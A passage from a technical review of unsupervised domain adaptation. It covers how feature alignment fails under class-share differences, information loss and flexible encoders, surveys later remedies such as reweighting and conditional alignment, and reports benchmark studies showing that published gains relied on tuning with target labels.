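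When the class shares are equal, the lower bound is zero, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is uninformative in this case. Alignment can still be harmful, as in the interval example, where half of the inputs have label 1 in both domains but the errors add up to 1.

Covariate shift alone often makes class proportions differ between the source and the target. If a disease is more common among the old and the target has a larger share of old patients, it will also have a larger share of sick patients, even though the risk at each age is the same.

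### Experiments with digits

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on pairs of digit datasets drawn from MNIST, SVHN and USPS, a set of handwritten postal digits. They reduced every image to 16 by 16 greyscale pixels so that one small network with two convolutional layers could process them all. In each of the four pairs they report, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then declined gradually, while accuracy on the source training images kept rising throughout.

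They then increased the difference in class shares. In one experiment they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST, which cut their share of the source from about half to less than a quarter, and used all of USPS as the target. In another they kept only zeros and ones in both datasets and removed 70% of MNIST's zeros. The later decline in target accuracy was larger in both experiments, averaged over five runs.

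Causes other than alignment can also make target accuracy peak and then fall. In Ganin and colleagues' runs on the Office photographs, the late fall was larger without the domain classifier, so some of the decline may come from ordinary overfitting to the source. Longer training also changes the encoder, the label predictor and the domain classifier together, so these curves cannot show which of them is responsible. A developer without target labels could not have found the peak anyway, because only source accuracy was visible during training, and it did not reveal the problem.

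Two other experiments isolate the effect of class shares better. Johansson and colleagues used MNIST as both source and target, and removed digits one at a time from the target only. The source still contained every kind of image in the target, so a source-only model should do well. DANN's target error rose steadily as they removed more digits. In the second experiment, the target was MNIST-M, which places the same digits over colour photographs. DANN helped when few digits were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than the source-only model.

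Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, also adapted from MNIST to MNIST-M, but sampled the target digits unevenly, with sampling weights that differed by a factor of up to 15. DANN did worse as the imbalance grew. They then used the target's true class shares, which a developer would not have, to sample the source digits in the same proportions, and DANN worked again. Nothing else about the task had changed, so this is good evidence that the mismatch in class shares caused the decline.

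Johansson and colleagues also tested whether the aligned features could still distinguish the target digits. They froze DANN's encoder and trained a new label predictor on its features with target labels. The new predictor was almost as accurate as a model trained entirely on target labels. The features still distinguished the digits, but the encoder had mapped some target digits to regions where the original predictor, trained on source labels, predicted other digits. The interval example is similar, because swapping the predictor's two outputs would make every target prediction right.

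### Losing information that the target needs

Features can also lose the information altogether. An encoder is invertible if one can recover the input from its features. Most encoders are not, and two inputs that share a feature value z become indistinguishable to the predictor. The probability of a label given z is then an average over all the inputs x that share that value, weighted by how common each is in the domain:

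P_T(y|z) = Σ P(y|x) p_T(x) / Σ p_T(x)

The source version uses p_S instead of p_T. Under covariate shift, P(y|x) is the same in both formulas, but the weights differ, so P(y|z) can differ too.

Suppose 90% of source patients are young and 10% are old, while the target has 50% of each. A disease affects 10% of young patients and 60% of old ones, and age group is the only input. The best rule is to classify old patients as sick and young ones as healthy. If the encoder drops age, the best remaining rule is to classify everyone as healthy.

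| Features | Discrepancy | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.40 | 13% | 25% |
| Nothing | 0 | 15% | 35% |

Dropping age removes the whole discrepancy and adds only 2 points to the source error, because the source has few old patients. Training will therefore drop age if the objective gives alignment even moderate weight. This raises the target error by 10 points. No new predictor could reverse that increase, even with target labels, because the encoder has discarded the only information that separates high-risk from low-risk patients. In the UK Biobank experiment of Dockès and colleagues, removing the part of each feature that age predicts had a similar effect.

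Johansson and colleagues split the target error into two parts to show this loss of accuracy. One part is the error the model would have on the target if the source's P(y|z) also held there. Developers can estimate or bound it with source labels and unlabelled target inputs, by weighting source examples where the source features cover the target and adding a penalty where they don't. The other part, which they call the excess target information loss, is the extra error from the difference between P_T(y|z) and P_S(y|z). In the age example, the model without age appears to have a target error of 15%, and the excess loss adds another 20 points.

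The excess loss is zero if the encoder is invertible, or if the information it discards matters equally for both domains. But an invertible encoder cannot make the source cover more of the target, so alignment has to discard information. Whether this helps depends on which information is discarded. To adapt from MNIST to MNIST-M, for example, a network has to ignore the coloured backgrounds.

Wu, Guo and colleagues turned the split into an exact equation for a given encoder and the best source predictor on top of it. Target error equals source error, plus the change in error from moving to the target's mix of feature values, plus the change in error from moving to the target's P(y|z). DANN's training objective covers the second term but not the third, which alignment can increase, as in the interval example.

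### Why unlabelled data cannot settle it

Johansson and colleagues give an example in which nobody could tell from the data which information to keep. The inputs are points in a square with horizontal coordinate x₁ and vertical coordinate x₂, both between −1 and 1. Source points fill the upper left and lower right quadrants, and target points fill the other two. The label is 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. The encoder can keep only one coordinate.

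| Quadrant | Domain | True label | Prediction from x₂ (1 if positive) | Prediction from x₁ (1 if negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | Source | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower right | Source | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper right | Target | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower left | Target | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each coordinate on its own is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 in both domains, so both encoders align the domains perfectly. Both also allow a perfect source predictor, but that predictor labels every target point correctly if the encoder keeps x₂ and incorrectly if it keeps x₁.

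The learner sees the labels in the first two rows and only the positions of the points in the last two. If the true rule had been "label 1 when x₁ is negative", the learner would have seen the same data, and x₁ would have been the right choice. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better measure of alignment would help. The classes have equal shares and a perfect invariant representation exists, so the example also shows that training can fail to find good aligned features even when they exist. The 2010 impossibility theorems of Ben-David, Lu and colleagues had already shown the same for fixed classifiers.

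Alignment can still identify the right features when the wrong ones fail to align. Wu, Guo and colleagues change the example so that all target points lie on the vertical line x₁ = 0. Keeping x₁ would now give a constant in the target and a range of values in the source, so only x₂ aligns the domains, and x₂ is the correct feature. They argue that adaptation from MNIST to MNIST-M works for the same reason. Digit shape is the only useful signal the two datasets share, so an encoder that aligns them has to rely on it. This plausibly explains DANN's success on that pair, but they offer it as an interpretation and did not examine the features.

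### Alignment penalises harmless differences

Alignment removes some differences between source and target that do not need correcting. When the source covers every target input, a flexible enough model can learn to predict well on the target from source labels alone, but an alignment penalty based on the distance between the distributions still penalises their mismatch.

Johansson and colleagues illustrate this with two invented problems. In the first, the source covers the whole target but its density has a different shape. In the second, part of the target lies outside the source, so no method can learn the labels there without further assumptions. The maximum mean discrepancy, the kernel distance that many alignment methods minimise, is smaller in the second problem. A network trained with that penalty would therefore be pushed harder to change its features in the first problem, which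 source-only training could solve. MNIST with digits missing from the target is a practical case of the first kind, and DANN increased target error on it.

### More flexible encoders

A more flexible encoder can align the domains in more ways, including wrong ones. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2019), in *The Role of Embedding Complexity in Domain-invariant Representations*, show this with two classes in a plane, where the source and target occupy separate regions and have slightly different class shares.

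Suppose 51% of source points and 49% of target points are positive. A flexible encoder can map the target's negatives, which make up 51% of the target, exactly onto the source's positives, and the target's positives onto the source's negatives. The alignment is then perfect and the source error is zero, but the target error is 100%. A linear encoder cannot swap the classes in this way. At best it matches positives with positives, which leaves a mismatch of 2 points in the class shares but gets every target point right. The usual training objective is lower for the swapped mapping, so a network that can represent this mapping and optimises the objective perfectly will get every target point wrong.

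Chuang and colleagues add a term for this to the target-error bound. It measures how much the rate of disagreement between two encoders followed by the same predictor can differ between the source and the target, taking the largest difference over all such pairs. As the set of available encoders becomes richer, this term cannot shrink, but the discrepancy between source and target features can, because richer encoders align them better. The bound is therefore lowest at an intermediate level of encoder flexibility. Because it is only an upper bound, it cannot prove that a flexible encoder will raise target error.

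They tested the prediction by adding layers to DANN's encoder and leaving the label predictor alone. They added up to 6 convolutional layers on MNIST to MNIST-M and up to 24 on SVHN to MNIST. Target error fell and then rose as the encoder became deeper. On the first pair, error with too many layers was 19.8% higher than at the best depth, and on the second it was 8.8% higher. They found the same U-shaped pattern on Amazon reviews and on Office photographs, where the encoder started from the features of a large pretrained network.

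Several comparisons suggest that the encoder's flexibility caused the rise in target error. Source error hardly changed with the encoder's depth, so the deeper networks could still learn the task. Adding 7 layers to the label predictor, rather than the encoder, lowered target error by 0.9%. The width of the encoder's layers mattered less than their number. With the total number of layers fixed, changing the layer at which the domains were aligned changed target error by up to 19.5% on MNIST to MNIST-M. However, deeper encoders may also make adversarial training less stable, and these experiments do not rule that out.

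MNIST-M contains the same digits as MNIST, so the two datasets have nearly equal class shares and the lower bound of Zhao and colleagues is close to zero. The extra error on this pair therefore has little to do with class shares, and probably comes from matching images of one digit to images of another, as in the interval example.

The type of encoder also mattered. A convolutional network processes every part of an image in the same way, which limits how it can rearrange the data. When Chuang and colleagues replaced it with a fully connected network, which lacks this restriction, DANN had a higher target error on MNIST to MNIST-M than a model trained only on the source. This negative transfer occurred on the pair that researchers often use to show that alignment works.

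Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020) show how this ambiguity can signal high target error in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*. They collect a set of models with low source error and well-aligned features, and measure how often a given model disagrees with them on unlabelled target inputs. The model's target error is at most its highest disagreement rate with any member of the set, plus the lowest target error in the set.

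In the two-quadrant example, the set would contain a model that uses x₁ and one that uses x₂. They disagree about every target point, so the method shows that either could be completely wrong, but it cannot identify the good one. Low disagreement is less informative because it is reassuring only if at least one model in the set is accurate on the target. If every model has matched the classes in the same wrong way, they will all agree.

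## Attempts to keep alignment without the loss, 2018 to 2026

Other researchers have tried to change alignment itself so that it does not force errors when class proportions differ between the source and target, match classes to the wrong ones, or discard information about the label. Every such change adds an assumption about the target, usually about its missing labels.

### Relaxed alignment

Perfect alignment requires p_T(z) = p_S(z) for every feature value z. With 50% sick patients in the source and 90% in the target, this forces errors. Wu and colleagues replace the equality with a cap:

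p_T(z) ≤ (1 + β) p_S(z) for every z

With β = 0 this is the same as the equality, because both densities integrate to 1. With a larger β, a feature value can be much rarer in the target than in the source, but at most 1 + β times as common. A predictor that gets every source patient right calls 50% of them sick, so it can call up to 50% × (1 + β) of the target patients sick.

| β | Largest share of the target it can call sick | Lowest possible target error |
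|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0% |

A developer can choose β without knowing the exact class shares in the target. With two equally common source classes, β = 1 allows any mix in the target, and with ten, β = 9 does. But the bound on target error grows with β. If P(y|z) is the same in both domains, target error is at most 1 + β times source error, so with a source error of 5%, it is at most 10% for β = 1 and 50% for β = 9.

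The cap does not stop an encoder from swapping the classes. With β = 1, the encoder could give the target's sick patients the features of healthy source patients, and vice versa. The largest ratio would be 90% / 50% = 1.8, under the cap of 2, but the target error would be 100%. Wu and colleagues rule this out by assuming connectedness, which roughly means that from almost every target input, a chain of small steps through inputs with the same label leads to an input that the source also covers. If the classes are far enough apart in feature space, a smooth encoder then cannot put the two ends of the chain in different classes. The assumption fails in the interval example, where a gap separates the source inputs from the target inputs.

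On synthetic data where one class made up 50% of one domain and 90% of the other, a source-only model reached 89.4% target accuracy, DANN 59.1% and the relaxed versions up to 99.9%. DANN's result was just below 60%, the highest accuracy possible for a perfectly aligned model with no source errors.

### Reweighting the source classes before aligning

Tachet des Combes and colleagues keep the equality but first weight the source classes to match the target's class shares. Their assumption, generalised label shift, is that the features within each class have the same distribution in both domains:

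P_S(z | y) = P_T(z | y) for every class y

Ordinary label shift requires the raw inputs within each class to have the same distribution in both domains, which is unrealistic when one domain is drawings and the other photographs. Generalised label shift requires this only of the learned representation. Unlike perfect alignment, it also allows a classifier to be perfect in both domains when their class shares differ. If it holds, any classifier that uses the representation has the same error rate within each class in both domains. Each domain's overall error is a weighted average of those rates, so the source and target errors add up to at most twice the highest error rate for any class in the source domain.

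In the patient example, the weights are 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for the sick and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for the healthy. The weighted source is 90% sick, so a perfect predictor labels 90% of patients sick in both the weighted source and the target, and the forced error disappears. The mean squared weight is 1.64, so 1,000 source patients count as about 610 in the weighted comparison.

The developer has to estimate the weights without target labels. Tachet des Combes and colleagues adapt a method that Lipton and colleagues had used for label shift. Let C be a table of how often the predictor gives each label to each true class in the source, and let μ be the shares of its predictions in the target. Under generalised label shift, the weights solve

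C w = μ

Suppose the predictor recognises 90% of sick source patients and wrongly calls 20% of healthy ones sick. In the target it will call 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83% sick. The equations are then

0.45 w₁ + 0.10 w₂ = 0.83

0.05 w₁ + 0.40 w₂ = 0.17

and the solution is w₁ = 1.8 and w₂ = 0.2. A developer who took the 83% at face value would weight the source to 83% sick, and alignment would still force a target error of 7% on a predictor with no source errors. Small samples can give negative solutions, so the method looks for the non-negative weights that come closest to solving the equations.

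The estimate can be badly wrong if the features within a class differ between domains. If the predictor recognises only 60% of sick target patients, it labels 56% of all target patients sick. The estimated sick share of the target is then 51% instead of 90%, and almost all of the forced error returns.

Training starts with all weights equal to 1. After each pass through the data, the algorithm re-estimates the weights and moves halfway towards the new values. In the domain loss, each source example counts in proportion to the weight of its class. This procedure can also get stuck on wrong weights. Suppose the network has perfectly aligned the unweighted source with the target and classifies every source patient correctly. It then classifies 50% of the target as sick, and the equations return weights of 1. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the estimate always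 equals the weights used for alignment. They present this as a sign of stability, but it also means that the method has to find good weights before it aligns the features using bad ones. In their digit experiment, the weights improved throughout training but did not quite reach the true values.

The table gives target accuracy in per cent. In the "unequal" rows, the researchers kept only 30% of the source examples for half of the classes. In VisDA, the source images are computer-generated and the target images are photographs. Office-Home contains images of everyday objects in four visual styles.

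| Dataset | Source-only | DANN | Reweighted DANN | Reweighted with true shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and USPS digits | 77.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| Digits, unequal | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| VisDA | 48.4 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| VisDA, unequal | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Office-Home, unequal | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

Reweighting helped most where the class shares differed most. It also beat DANN on all 100 digit tasks made from random subsets of the classes, by 6.55 points on average. When the researchers weighted the two training losses separately, nearly all of the gain came from weighting the domain loss. The figures are the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, which favours plain DANN because its accuracy on the unequal digits fell after a few passes through the data.

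### Aligning each class with predicted labels

If the two domains have equal class shares, the weights are all 1, so reweighting would not prevent the swap in the interval example. A more direct remedy is to align source dogs with target dogs and source cats with target cats. The target labels are missing, so these methods use the network's own predictions instead.

Conditional domain-adversarial networks (CDAN) give the domain classifier one copy of the features for each class, multiplied by the predicted probability of that class. If the network is 99% sure that a picture shows a dog, the dog copy is almost unchanged and the others are almost zero. The domain classifier therefore mostly compares source and target pictures with the same predicted label. In the experiments of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, CDAN scored 88.2% on the unequal digits task, against 83.2% for DANN, and 60.2%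 on the unequal VisDA task, against 52.9%. Adding class weights raised CDAN's scores to 93.2% and 65.8%.

Alignment that relies on predicted labels can reinforce wrong predictions. Suppose source features centre on 0 for healthy patients and on 10 for sick ones, with the boundary at 5. A new scanner reads high, so a healthy target patient has a feature of 6. The network predicts "sick", and alignment moves the feature towards 10. The wrong prediction becomes confident, so a method that trains only on confident predictions will use it as a label. In the interval example, the network gives every target input the label of the source inputs with the same feature. The domains then match perfectly within each predicted class, so CDAN has no mismatch to correct.

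Li, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation*, face the same circularity in a harder setting, where each domain may contain classes that the other lacks. Their alignment term compares the joint distributions of inputs and labels, so it needs target labels from the classifier, while the best classifier depends on the alignment term. They alternate between the two and accept predicted labels gradually, starting with the most confident. They also describe a finding by Gao and colleagues that early training aligns many target examples from unknown classes with the shared classes, and later training may not undo this. Their bound on target error is also circular, because one of its terms is the target error on the shared classes.

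### Class information in the weaker directions

Even when classes match correctly, adversarial training can blur the differences between them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Transferability vs. Discriminability* by splitting a batch of features into directions, each with a singular value that measures how much the batch varies along it. They measured how well a direction transfers by its angle to the direction of the same rank in the other domain. They measured how well the features separate the classes by a classifier's error and by the ratio of between-class to within-class variation.

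Adversarial training made the classes harder to separate. The feature directions with the largest singular values carried most of what transfers between domains, and training suppressed the others too strongly. *Towards Category and Domain Alignment* (2021) explains that the weaker directions contain both differences between the domains and details needed to tell classes apart. For example, a few strong directions might separate animals from vehicles, while many weak ones separate breeds of dog. Accuracy drops mainly on the target domain, because the source labels protect the details needed to classify source data.

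Chen and colleagues' remedy, batch spectral penalisation, adds a penalty on the largest singular values to the training loss, which makes the other directions relatively stronger. They report that it significantly improved representative adversarial methods. The penalty does not use target labels, but it can strengthen differences between cameras along with useful detail, since both can lie in the same weak directions. The method relies on the detail improving accuracy more than the returning mismatch reduces it.

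### Weights combined with invariance

Bouvier and colleagues separate the ways in which alignment fails in a new bound on target error, measured as squared error:

target error ≤ weighted source error + 6 · INV + 2 · TSF + N

The invariance error INV is the mismatch between the weighted source features and the target features. The transferability error TSF measures how much the labels of matching features differ between the two domains. N is the error that would remain if a predictor on these features had unlimited target labels, so it measures the information the features have lost.

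In the interval example, INV and N are zero, and TSF accounts for the whole failure. In the example where the encoder drops age, N rises from 0.33 to 0.46. The constants 6 and 2 make the bound loose, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for predicting an error rate.

Without weights, INV and TSF can both be zero only if features and labels have the same joint distribution in both domains, which requires equal class shares. With a weight w(z) on each feature value, both are zero when w(z) = p_T(z)/p_S(z) and P(y|z) is the same in the two domains, which is covariate shift in feature space. The class shares may then differ.

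TSF depends on target labels, so Bouvier and colleagues use predicted labels instead. They train the features to minimise only TSF and use the weights to control the mismatch in the features. On digits and Office photographs with strongly altered source class shares, they report that methods based on invariant features deteriorated considerably while theirs stayed robust. Their method still depends on the quality of the predicted labels, so it can still make the self-reinforcing errors of class-by-class alignment.

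Another way to avoid losing information is to leave the features unchanged. Imani, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift*, adjust only a linear classifier. They observed that labels mostly vary along the few directions in which the inputs vary most. In the task of separating the first two digit classes in MNIST, for instance, 2 of 580 directions capture nearly all of what a linear model can fit. Their training loss therefore penalises predictions that vary along the target's weaker directions. The method does not require a small joint optimal error.

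In the simplest example, the source is an elongated cloud of points labeled by which end they are nearer, and the target is the same cloud rotated. The method finds the right boundary for the target. But a cloud rotated by 210 degrees looks the same as one rotated by 30 degrees, except that the labels are swapped. The method always picks the smaller rotation, so if the true rotation were 210 degrees, it would get every target point wrong.

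### Building damage after disasters

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping*, train models on satellite images of past disasters to find damaged buildings after a new one. The share of damaged buildings varies widely between disasters. Among the buildings they studied in the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, it was 14% in the Eaton Fire and 65% in the Palisades Fire. If a developer perfectly aligned the two fires' features, a classifier using those features would have error rates on the two fires that add up to at least 51%. Damage also looks different after a tornado than after a fire.

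They give a lower bound on target error for features that keep only information shared with the source. Let X, Y and Z be the input, label and features of a target example, and let K be some information that comes from the source. Then

H(Y | Z) + I(X; Z | K) ≥ H(Y | K)

H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains once the features are known. I(X; Z | K) is the information the features contain about the input beyond what K gives. If I(X; Z | K) is zero, the features leave at least as much uncertainty about the label as K does, and Fano's inequality gives a minimum error from that uncertainty.

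First let K be the label that a source model would predict for the target input. If the source model mislabels 20% of each of two equally common classes, the remaining uncertainty about the true label is 0.72 bits, and the minimum error is 20%. As expected, the bound implies that features containing only the source model's prediction cannot give a lower error than the source model itself.

Their second case, on class shares, is much less informative. Wang and colleagues pair each target example with a source example so that the labels agree as often as possible, and let K be the source example. If 50% of source patients and 90% of target patients are sick, the lower bound on target error is about 7%. But the two patients in a pair are different people, and a healthy source patient has a sick partner 80% of the time. Features that contain nothing beyond what the source patient reveals must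 therefore be the same for everyone, so they cannot distinguish sick from healthy target patients. Calling everyone sick would give an error of 10%, so the bound is correct, but it does not apply to the features that alignment produces in practice.

Their experiments are more persuasive about the need for information from the target. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, which combine the share of damaged buildings found with the share of alarms that are correct. TPDS and DCPL adapt a source model without target labels. PANDA, the method of Wang and colleagues, also uses 400 labelled damaged buildings from the new disaster.

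| New disaster | Source-only | TPDS | DCPL | PANDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 38.6 | 43.0 | 88.2 | 91.7 |
| Volcano | 30.4 | 75.9 | 67.2 | 82.6 |
| Wildfire | 41.3 | 24.3 | 85.4 | 91.1 |

TPDS more than doubled the source-only score on the volcano but showed negative transfer (a score below the source-only model's) on the wildfire. DCPL came within 6 points of PANDA on two of the three disasters without target labels. Labels made more difference in the Los Angeles fires, where the source-only model found almost no damaged buildings, with an F1 below 1% in both. With 50 labelled damaged buildings, PANDA scored 93.3% on the Eaton Fire, compared with 62.5% for DCPL, and 83.5% on the Palisades Fire, compared with 71.8%.

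PANDA also relies on predicted labels for the remaining buildings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular, because good features and reliable labels depend on each other. They use a second classifier to decide which predicted labels to accept. Without it, the volcano score fell from 82.6% to 40.7%.

### When source and target risk coincide

Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the most favourable theoretical result for alignment in *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. Their method, JCAR, first trains an encoder on unlabelled inputs from both domains. The contrastive part of the loss trains the encoder to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture and dissimilar features to different pictures. The adversarial part works as in DANN. JCAR then freezes the encoder and trains a predictor on its features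 with source labels.

Under their theorem's assumptions, the expected excess risk (the loss of the trained model minus that of the ideal encoder and predictor) is the same in the source and the target, so alignment does not reduce accuracy. With enough unlabelled data, this risk shrinks as source labels are added, at the same rate as in their work on weighting in a learned space. But with 100 input dimensions, 5 features and a smoothness of 2, reaching that rate with even 100 labels would require about 10⁴⁸ unlabelled inputs, ignoring constants.

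The equality between source and target depends on two conditions:

P_S(z) = P_T(z) and P_S(y|z) = P_T(y|z)

The first condition can be tested approximately without labels, by training a new domain classifier on the features. The encoder may well fail this test, because it is trained to minimise the sum of the contrastive and adversarial losses, and some mismatch might remain if it lowers the contrastive loss. Testing the second condition requires labels, since the interval example passes the first test perfectly but violates the second condition at every feature value. In that example, a single labelled target input would reveal the problem.

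Together, the two conditions mean that features and labels have the same joint distribution in both domains, so the class shares must be equal. The theorem therefore does not apply to the patient example or the two Los Angeles fires. Equal shares are plausible when a researcher has balanced both datasets or when two cameras photograph the same objects, but much less plausible across different hospitals or disasters.

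The theorem also assumes that an encoder with a nearly optimal pretraining loss is close to the ideal encoder. Several encoders can have the same loss, for example if two features trade places, so Jiao and colleagues fix the order of the features by convention. Encoders that match the classes differently are a more serious problem. The adversarial loss is the same for a correct match and a swap, so the contrastive loss would have to be lower for the correct match. This might happen if altered versions of source dogs look more like target dogs than like target cats. Jiao and colleagues mention a 2022 theory by Kendrick Shen and colleagues that explains transfer through connections of this kind. Like Wu and colleagues' connectedness, these connections involve the target's true classes, so a developer can judge them only from knowledge of the subject.

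In the main experiments, Jiao and colleagues trained networks from random starting parameters. The table gives the average target accuracy of ResNets, in per cent, over six transfers on each dataset.

| Dataset | Source-only | CDAN | DANN | JCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (31 classes) | 15.3 | 14.7 | 29.1 | 24.7 |
| Office-Home (65 classes) | 9.7 | 9.2 | 9.3 | 7.4 |

On Office, JCAR beat the source-only model on all six transfers and beat DANN on four. DANN still had the higher average because it did far better on transfers between webcam and digital-camera pictures. On Office-Home, JCAR was worse than the source-only model on every transfer. A version based on a vision transformer, another type of image network, did better and beat its own baseline on nine of the twelve transfers. All of these accuracies are so low that they are weak evidence about networks good enough to use.

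## Reviews and benchmarks, and the effect of pretrained models, 2010 to 2026

Most of the experiments so far come from researchers testing their own methods. Reviews and benchmarks compare many methods under the same conditions, and the benchmarks published since 2021 found much smaller gains than the original papers reported.

### How the reviews sorted the methods

*A Survey on Transfer Learning* (Pan and Yang, 2010) covers a wider field than domain adaptation. Transfer learning is any use of knowledge from one problem to help with another, even if the two problems have different labels. Unsupervised domain adaptation belongs to the survey's "transductive" setting, in which the task stays the same and the domain changes. Pan and Yang sort methods by whether they transfer examples, features, model parameters or relationships between data points.

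Kouw and Loog review only methods for one source domain and one target domain, with no target labels. Sample-based methods weight the source examples, and feature-based methods transform the features. Inference-based methods adapt while fitting the model, for example by optimizing for the worst plausible target or by training on the model's own predictions.

| Review | Family | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
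| Pan and Yang | Examples | Parts of the source data are reusable after weighting |
| Pan and Yang | Features | A good representation for the target can carry knowledge from the source |
| Pan and Yang | Parameters | The source and target models share parameters, or prior beliefs about them |
| Pan and Yang | Relationships | Data points relate to one another in similar ways in both domains |
| Kouw and Loog | Sample-based | P(y\|x) is the same in both domains |
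| Kouw and Loog | Feature-based | Some transformation gives each class the same feature distribution in both domains |
| Kouw and Loog | Inference-based | Depends on the method, e.g. that the loss varies little within each region of inputs |

The assumptions behind weighting and transforming can contradict each other. In Kouw and Loog's heart-disease example, the patients in Budapest are younger than those in Long Beach. A sample-based method gives the older Budapest patients more weight, which is right if a 60-year-old has the same risk in both cities. A feature-based method might instead add, say, eight years to every Budapest patient's age and train on the result, which is right if a 52-year-old in Budapest has the same risk as a 60-year-old in Long Beach. Unless risk is the same at 52 and 60, at most one of these assumptions is true, and we cannot determine which from the unlabelled data.

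Later reviews sort the field in other ways. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* groups methods by use, including covariate shift, label shift, active learning, the correction of wrong labels, and fairness between groups. Chaddad, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification*, group them by technique, separating older methods that use hand-crafted features from deep networks and dividing the networks into adversarial and non-adversarial ones. Sorting by technique helps a programmer find a method, but it does not show which kind of shift the method can correct.

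Pan and Yang observed that most research asked what to transfer and how, and assumed that the two domains were related. If they are not, transfer can lower accuracy on the target, and Pan and Yang listed avoiding this "negative transfer" as an open problem. Ten years later, Zhang and colleagues surveyed negative transfer because nobody had yet reviewed it systematically. Kouw and Loog warn more specifically that matching the inputs of two domains does not imply that the labels will match too. Chaddad and colleagues cite a finding, consistent with the theory of class shares, that methods based on the maximum mean discrepancy do worse when they ignore changes in class proportions.

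### Target labels behind the published gains

Every adaptation method has settings, such as the strength of the alignment penalty, the step size and the number of training steps. Most benchmark researchers chose these settings by target accuracy, which developers cannot measure when they adapt without target labels.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021. Official code was available for 35 of them, and the code for 33 of those used target labels to choose settings. Only 11 of the 35 papers mentioned a method for choosing settings, and the code matched the description in only two of those. Six papers reported using a label-free method such as reverse validation or importance-weighted cross-validation, but the code for five of them used target labels.

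A user could reach an accuracy obtained this way only by already having the labels. The practice also favours methods with many settings, because the best of a hundred attempts looks better than the best of five. Researchers seldom reran baselines, so a carefully tuned new method was often compared with an old result. On Office, the largest average gap between the best method and the source-only baseline grew from 12.5 points in papers from 2017 to 26.5 points in papers from 2021.

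Musgrave and colleagues then retested algorithms from 20 papers on 19 pairs of domains. For each algorithm and pair, they tried 100 random settings, used target labels to choose the best, and averaged five runs. They measured accuracy on target images not used in training. The table gives the averages in per cent.

| Benchmark | Source-only | DANN | Best of 29 methods and combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
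| MNIST to MNIST-M | 57.7 | 93.8 | 95.9 |
| Office | 81.3 | 86.7 | 88.7 |
| Office-Home | 62.6 | 65.7 | 69.8 |

With equal tuning, the largest gain over the source-only baseline was 16.4 points on Office and 12.7 on Office-Home, compared with 26.5 and 32.5 in the 2021 papers. DANN, then about six years old, beat many later methods. Chen and colleagues had proposed batch spectral penalisation to restore detail that adversarial training suppresses, but adding it to DANN lowered average accuracy from 86.7% to 86.1% on Office and from 65.7% to 65.3% on Office-Home.

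Negative transfer was common in these tests even though target labels had guided every choice. With webcam pictures as the source and Amazon pictures as the target, the source-only model scored 73.2%, and 20 of the 29 methods and combinations scored lower. Musgrave and colleagues used the same optimiser and batch size for every method, so some algorithms may not have reached their best accuracy, but the source-only model was under the same restriction.

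They also tried to choose models without target labels. One score is higher for models whose predictions are individually confident but spread over all the classes. Deep embedded validation (DEV) measures the loss on source examples, weighting those that resemble the target more heavily. Soft neighbourhood density (SND) is higher for models that place each target input close to many others. At first, DEV and SND selected models that were no better than guessing, with 3.2% accuracy on the 31 classes of Office. SND gives a high score to a useless model that maps all target inputs to one point. DEV's formula divides by the variance of the weights, so its scores can become enormous when the weights are nearly equal.

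Excluding models with poor source accuracy helped DEV but not SND. With those models excluded, DEV chose a model with 67.0% accuracy when adapting from MNIST to MNIST-M, while the best available model reached 95.3%. On most pairs, choosing a model without labels reduced accuracy by more than the difference between the best algorithm and DANN.

Musgrave and colleagues considered labelling a few target examples to choose the settings, but argued that the labels would be better used for training. They may be right when the choice is between two good models, because an accuracy of about 70% estimated from 100 labels has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. But 100 labels would easily reveal that a model is guessing or has swapped two classes, and they add little to the training of a large network.

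### Choosing settings without labels

*Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) extended this work to 15 label-free scores. Ericsson, Li and Hospedales used 21 pairs of domains, six adaptation algorithms and ten random settings for each algorithm, and saved 20 versions of the model during each training run. They split the target data into one part for adaptation, one for computing the scores and one for the final test. Most earlier studies had reused the same target data for at least two of these purposes.

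The table shows the average target accuracy, in per cent, of models selected using three scores. V-measure rates how well a labelling agrees with the clusters in the data. Minimum class confusion (MCC) trains the network to make less ambiguous predictions between classes on target inputs, without aligning the domains.

| Algorithm | Chosen by source accuracy | Chosen by V-measure | Chosen by target labels | Saved models that beat the baseline |
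|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 63.5 | 48.0 | 65.6 | 18% |
| DANN | 62.4 | 64.6 | 68.3 | 25% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 63.8 | 66.0 | 67.4 | 30% |
| MCC | 69.1 | 69.7 | 72.4 | 43% |

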